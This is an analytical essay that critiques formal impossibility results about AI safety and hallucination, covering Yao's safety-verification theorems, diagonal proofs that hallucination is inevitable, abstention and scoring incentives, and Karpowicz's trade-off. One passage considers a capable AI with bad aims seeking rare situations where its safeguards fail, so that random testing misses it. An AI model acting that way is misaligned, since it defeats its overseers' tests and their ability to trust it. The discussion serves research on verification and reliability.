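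The claim is false in general. Consider a network with one parameter, w, that receives an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs wx, or 0 if wx is negative. Suppose that only outputs above 1 are unsafe. Every w up to 0.9 then gives a policy that is safe by a margin of at least 0.1, and these values form an interval of infinite length. The proof wrongly assumes that every safe policy has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it. If a policy is safe by some margin, and the margin changes continuously with the parameters, as Yao accepts, then a small enough change in the parameters leaves the policy safe.

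Yao also reports a simulation of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, of which about 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent, a laxer standard than perfect safety.

Even if safe policies had measure zero, training might still find them. Yao's theorem about training assumes that the safe set has at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space or is otherwise comparably thin, that training starts from a random point, and that it follows a "generic" path, which has no special tendency to reach the safe set. But training is designed to move the parameters towards a target. Suppose we want two parameters to be exactly 3 and 5. This target is a single point in a plane, so it has measure zero. If each training step halves the distance to the target, training never reaches it exactly, but after thirty steps the remaining error is about a billionth of the original distance,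 which hardly matters.

This works because the training process can measure the model's remaining error. Nobody has a comparably reliable measure of how far a model is from being safe. That is a serious problem, but it is unrelated to the volume of the safe set.

Yao's second pillar is that checking a policy for safety is as hard as checking that a logical formula with m variables is true in all 2^m cases. The proof covers required error rates below 2^−m. Yao argues that a high-stakes system needs an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that this falls below 2^−m if the system is complex enough. But greater complexity lowers the threshold, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for m = 100. The one-in-a-billion standard is then much easier to test. If about three billion randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the system meets it.

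Random tests are informative only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. Yao argues that they will not, because a capable system with bad aims would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is the paper's best argument, since an intelligent opponent can make worst cases common.

Yao uses the sorting algorithm Quicksort as an example of a method with a bad worst case. Quicksort needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items, but up to 500 billion if an opponent who knows its rules arranges the list. Programmers largely avoid the problem by having Quicksort make random choices that the opponent cannot predict. It is still unknown whether engineers can find equally good defences against a hostile AI system, and Yao's theorems don't settle the question.

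### The diagonal proof about hallucination

Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating completely. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input, and assume that a program can compute f. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

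The proof uses the diagonal method, like Turing's. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list the inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define f to contradict the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on down the diagonal:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | yes |
| h₁ | yes | **yes** | no |
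| h₂ | no | no | **no** |
| f | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong on at least one input. If answers can be longer than "yes" or "no", f can differ on each input from *all* the models listed up to that point, so each model is wrong on all but finitely many inputs.

A program can list all the models that run in polynomial time, so there is a single f about which they all hallucinate. No program can list exactly the programs that always finish, so for computable models in general the theorem shows only that each model hallucinates about some f, which depends on the model. In both cases some program computes f and therefore never hallucinates about it, but that program is not one of the models that f was constructed to contradict.

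The theorem does show that no single training procedure can learn every computable f from examples. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns the order of some items and then has to predict which of two new items comes first. The examples do not determine the answer, so the proof can define the correct order as the opposite of whatever the model predicts. In real life, the order in which two films came out does not depend on a model's prediction, so a model that answered at random would be right half the time.

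Xu and colleagues describe their formal world as "a part of the real world" and infer from this that real models must hallucinate. But users care whether an answer is actually true, not whether it matches every function f that could have been the truth. A model that answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" is wrong in a formal world where f gives "5", but that isn't a defect in the model.

To connect the result with real questions, Xu and colleagues list some tasks that are too hard for models with limited running time. One is to write out every n-letter string from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 3 there are 8 strings, but for n = 50 there are more than 10¹⁵, so no existing model can finish. A person couldn't either, and would sensibly decline. They also include subset sum, assuming P ≠ NP, but a model could still solve every instance its users need.

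The paper acknowledges that its theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Most of the hallucinations people complain about, such as invented quotations and wrong dates, are errors of this kind, since looking up a date, for example, requires very little computation.

Xu and colleagues also claim as a "direct corollary" that language models cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions without external aids such as databases or human control. This does not follow, because the theorem does not show that errors will be frequent or will affect those decisions. Measured error rates are a much better reason for caution.

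The paper exempts models with external tools from the theorem because these can supply information about f beyond the training examples. The exemption is reasonable for a database of relevant facts. But a fixed model together with a fixed calculator is another program, so the diagonal method gives a new f on which the combination fails. The calculator still prevents mistakes in ordinary arithmetic, if the model uses it.

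### Errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs. They prove that the probability of an error can still be negligible if there is enough training data of sufficient quality.

The two results are compatible because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of all questions have one word, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. Only about one question in a billion then has more than 30 words. A model that answered every question of up to 30 words correctly and every longer one incorrectly would be wrong about infinitely many possible questions, but its users would hardly ever see an error.

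Real models may still not become that reliable. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹²⁰ possible strings of 30 words, so no training set can include them all. A model has to generalise, and making its errors negligible may take more data than anyone can collect. The distribution can also change after training, as new events and kinds of question arise. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) bases its case for inevitability on an open world of this kind.

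Another theorem uses a probability distribution to put a lower bound on the error rate. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things are true, must hallucinate at a rate of at least about the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no general pattern helps to predict. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model will make up birthdays at least about a fifth of the time. This result is much more informative than the diagonal proof, but it applies only to calibrated models, and developers can train a model to generate text differently.

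### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also abstain from answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, this program never hallucinates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess partly because of how developers score them. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50 per cent sure.

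Xu and colleagues agree that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, although their formal definition counts any output other than the correct one as an error, even "I don't know". They add that any model that answers questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". For the program with the calculator, that would be a world in which the calculator's sums are wrong.

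Abstaining makes a model less useful, and the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan implies that an accurate system must abstain on some problems that the people who trust it can solve. But for most purposes the important question is how often a model must abstain on ordinary questions, and none of these theorems gives a figure.

### Karpowicz's trade-off

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) examines how a model combines what it already knows, rather than what it can learn. It treats the model's parts as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and trying to influence the answer. The combined answer should meet four requirements: report the parts' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supply, keep every relevant part involved, and be the best answer the available knowledge supports.

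Karpowicz uses a theorem about auctions and similar mechanisms to prove that no way of combining the parts can always meet all four requirements. These requirements conflict when all the parts compete to assert a relevant fact they share, but not otherwise.

As Karpowicz says, this first version of the theorem is an idealisation, and the parts of a real network probably have nothing like a bidder's private interests. He therefore proves separate versions for parts that report probabilities and for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer adds up numerical scores from its parts and converts the total into probabilities. Suppose two parts each give the same answer odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, giving 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. This is correct if the parts use independent evidence and the two possible answers were equally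 likely to begin with. If both parts rely on the same evidence, the extra confidence is unjustified. In Karpowicz's theorem, the size of the excess depends on how we divide the network into parts and on the accounting rule we choose.

Karpowicz illustrates the trade-off with a question about the outcome of trade talks between two countries. The model knows that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. It could invent a 15 per cent cut in tariffs, which would satisfy the user but be false. It could say only that it doesn't know, which would leave out useful information. Or it could say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz considers this last answer flawed because users may find it less satisfying than a complete story. Most people who need to rely on the answer would consider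 it the best of the three, so the example depends a lot on how one defines "best".

Karpowicz's theorem is about excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, and he states that it does not show that a model's output must be false. He also compares his result with those of Gödel and Heisenberg, but offers the comparisons as speculation, "not as premises or consequences of the formal theorems".

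According to Karpowicz's summary, a 2024 paper by Banerjee and colleagues relies on Gödel more directly, using the incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model cannot verify its own answers because its training data are incomplete. This confuses two meanings of "incomplete". Gödel's theorem is about what a formal system can prove, whereas training data are incomplete only in that they leave out some facts.

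### Measured rates

Hallucination rates vary widely between models. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, leading models guessed on between 4 and 59 per cent of the questions they could not answer correctly. The diagonal proof applies equally to all of these models because they are all computable, so the difference must have other causes, such as how developers train their models to deal with uncertainty.

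These percentages leave out the questions that a model answers correctly, so they do not show which model is most useful. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest gives about 18 wrong answers. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest gives about 2. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the first model scores about 52 and the second about 38. If a wrong answer loses three points, the first scores about 17 and the second about 33.
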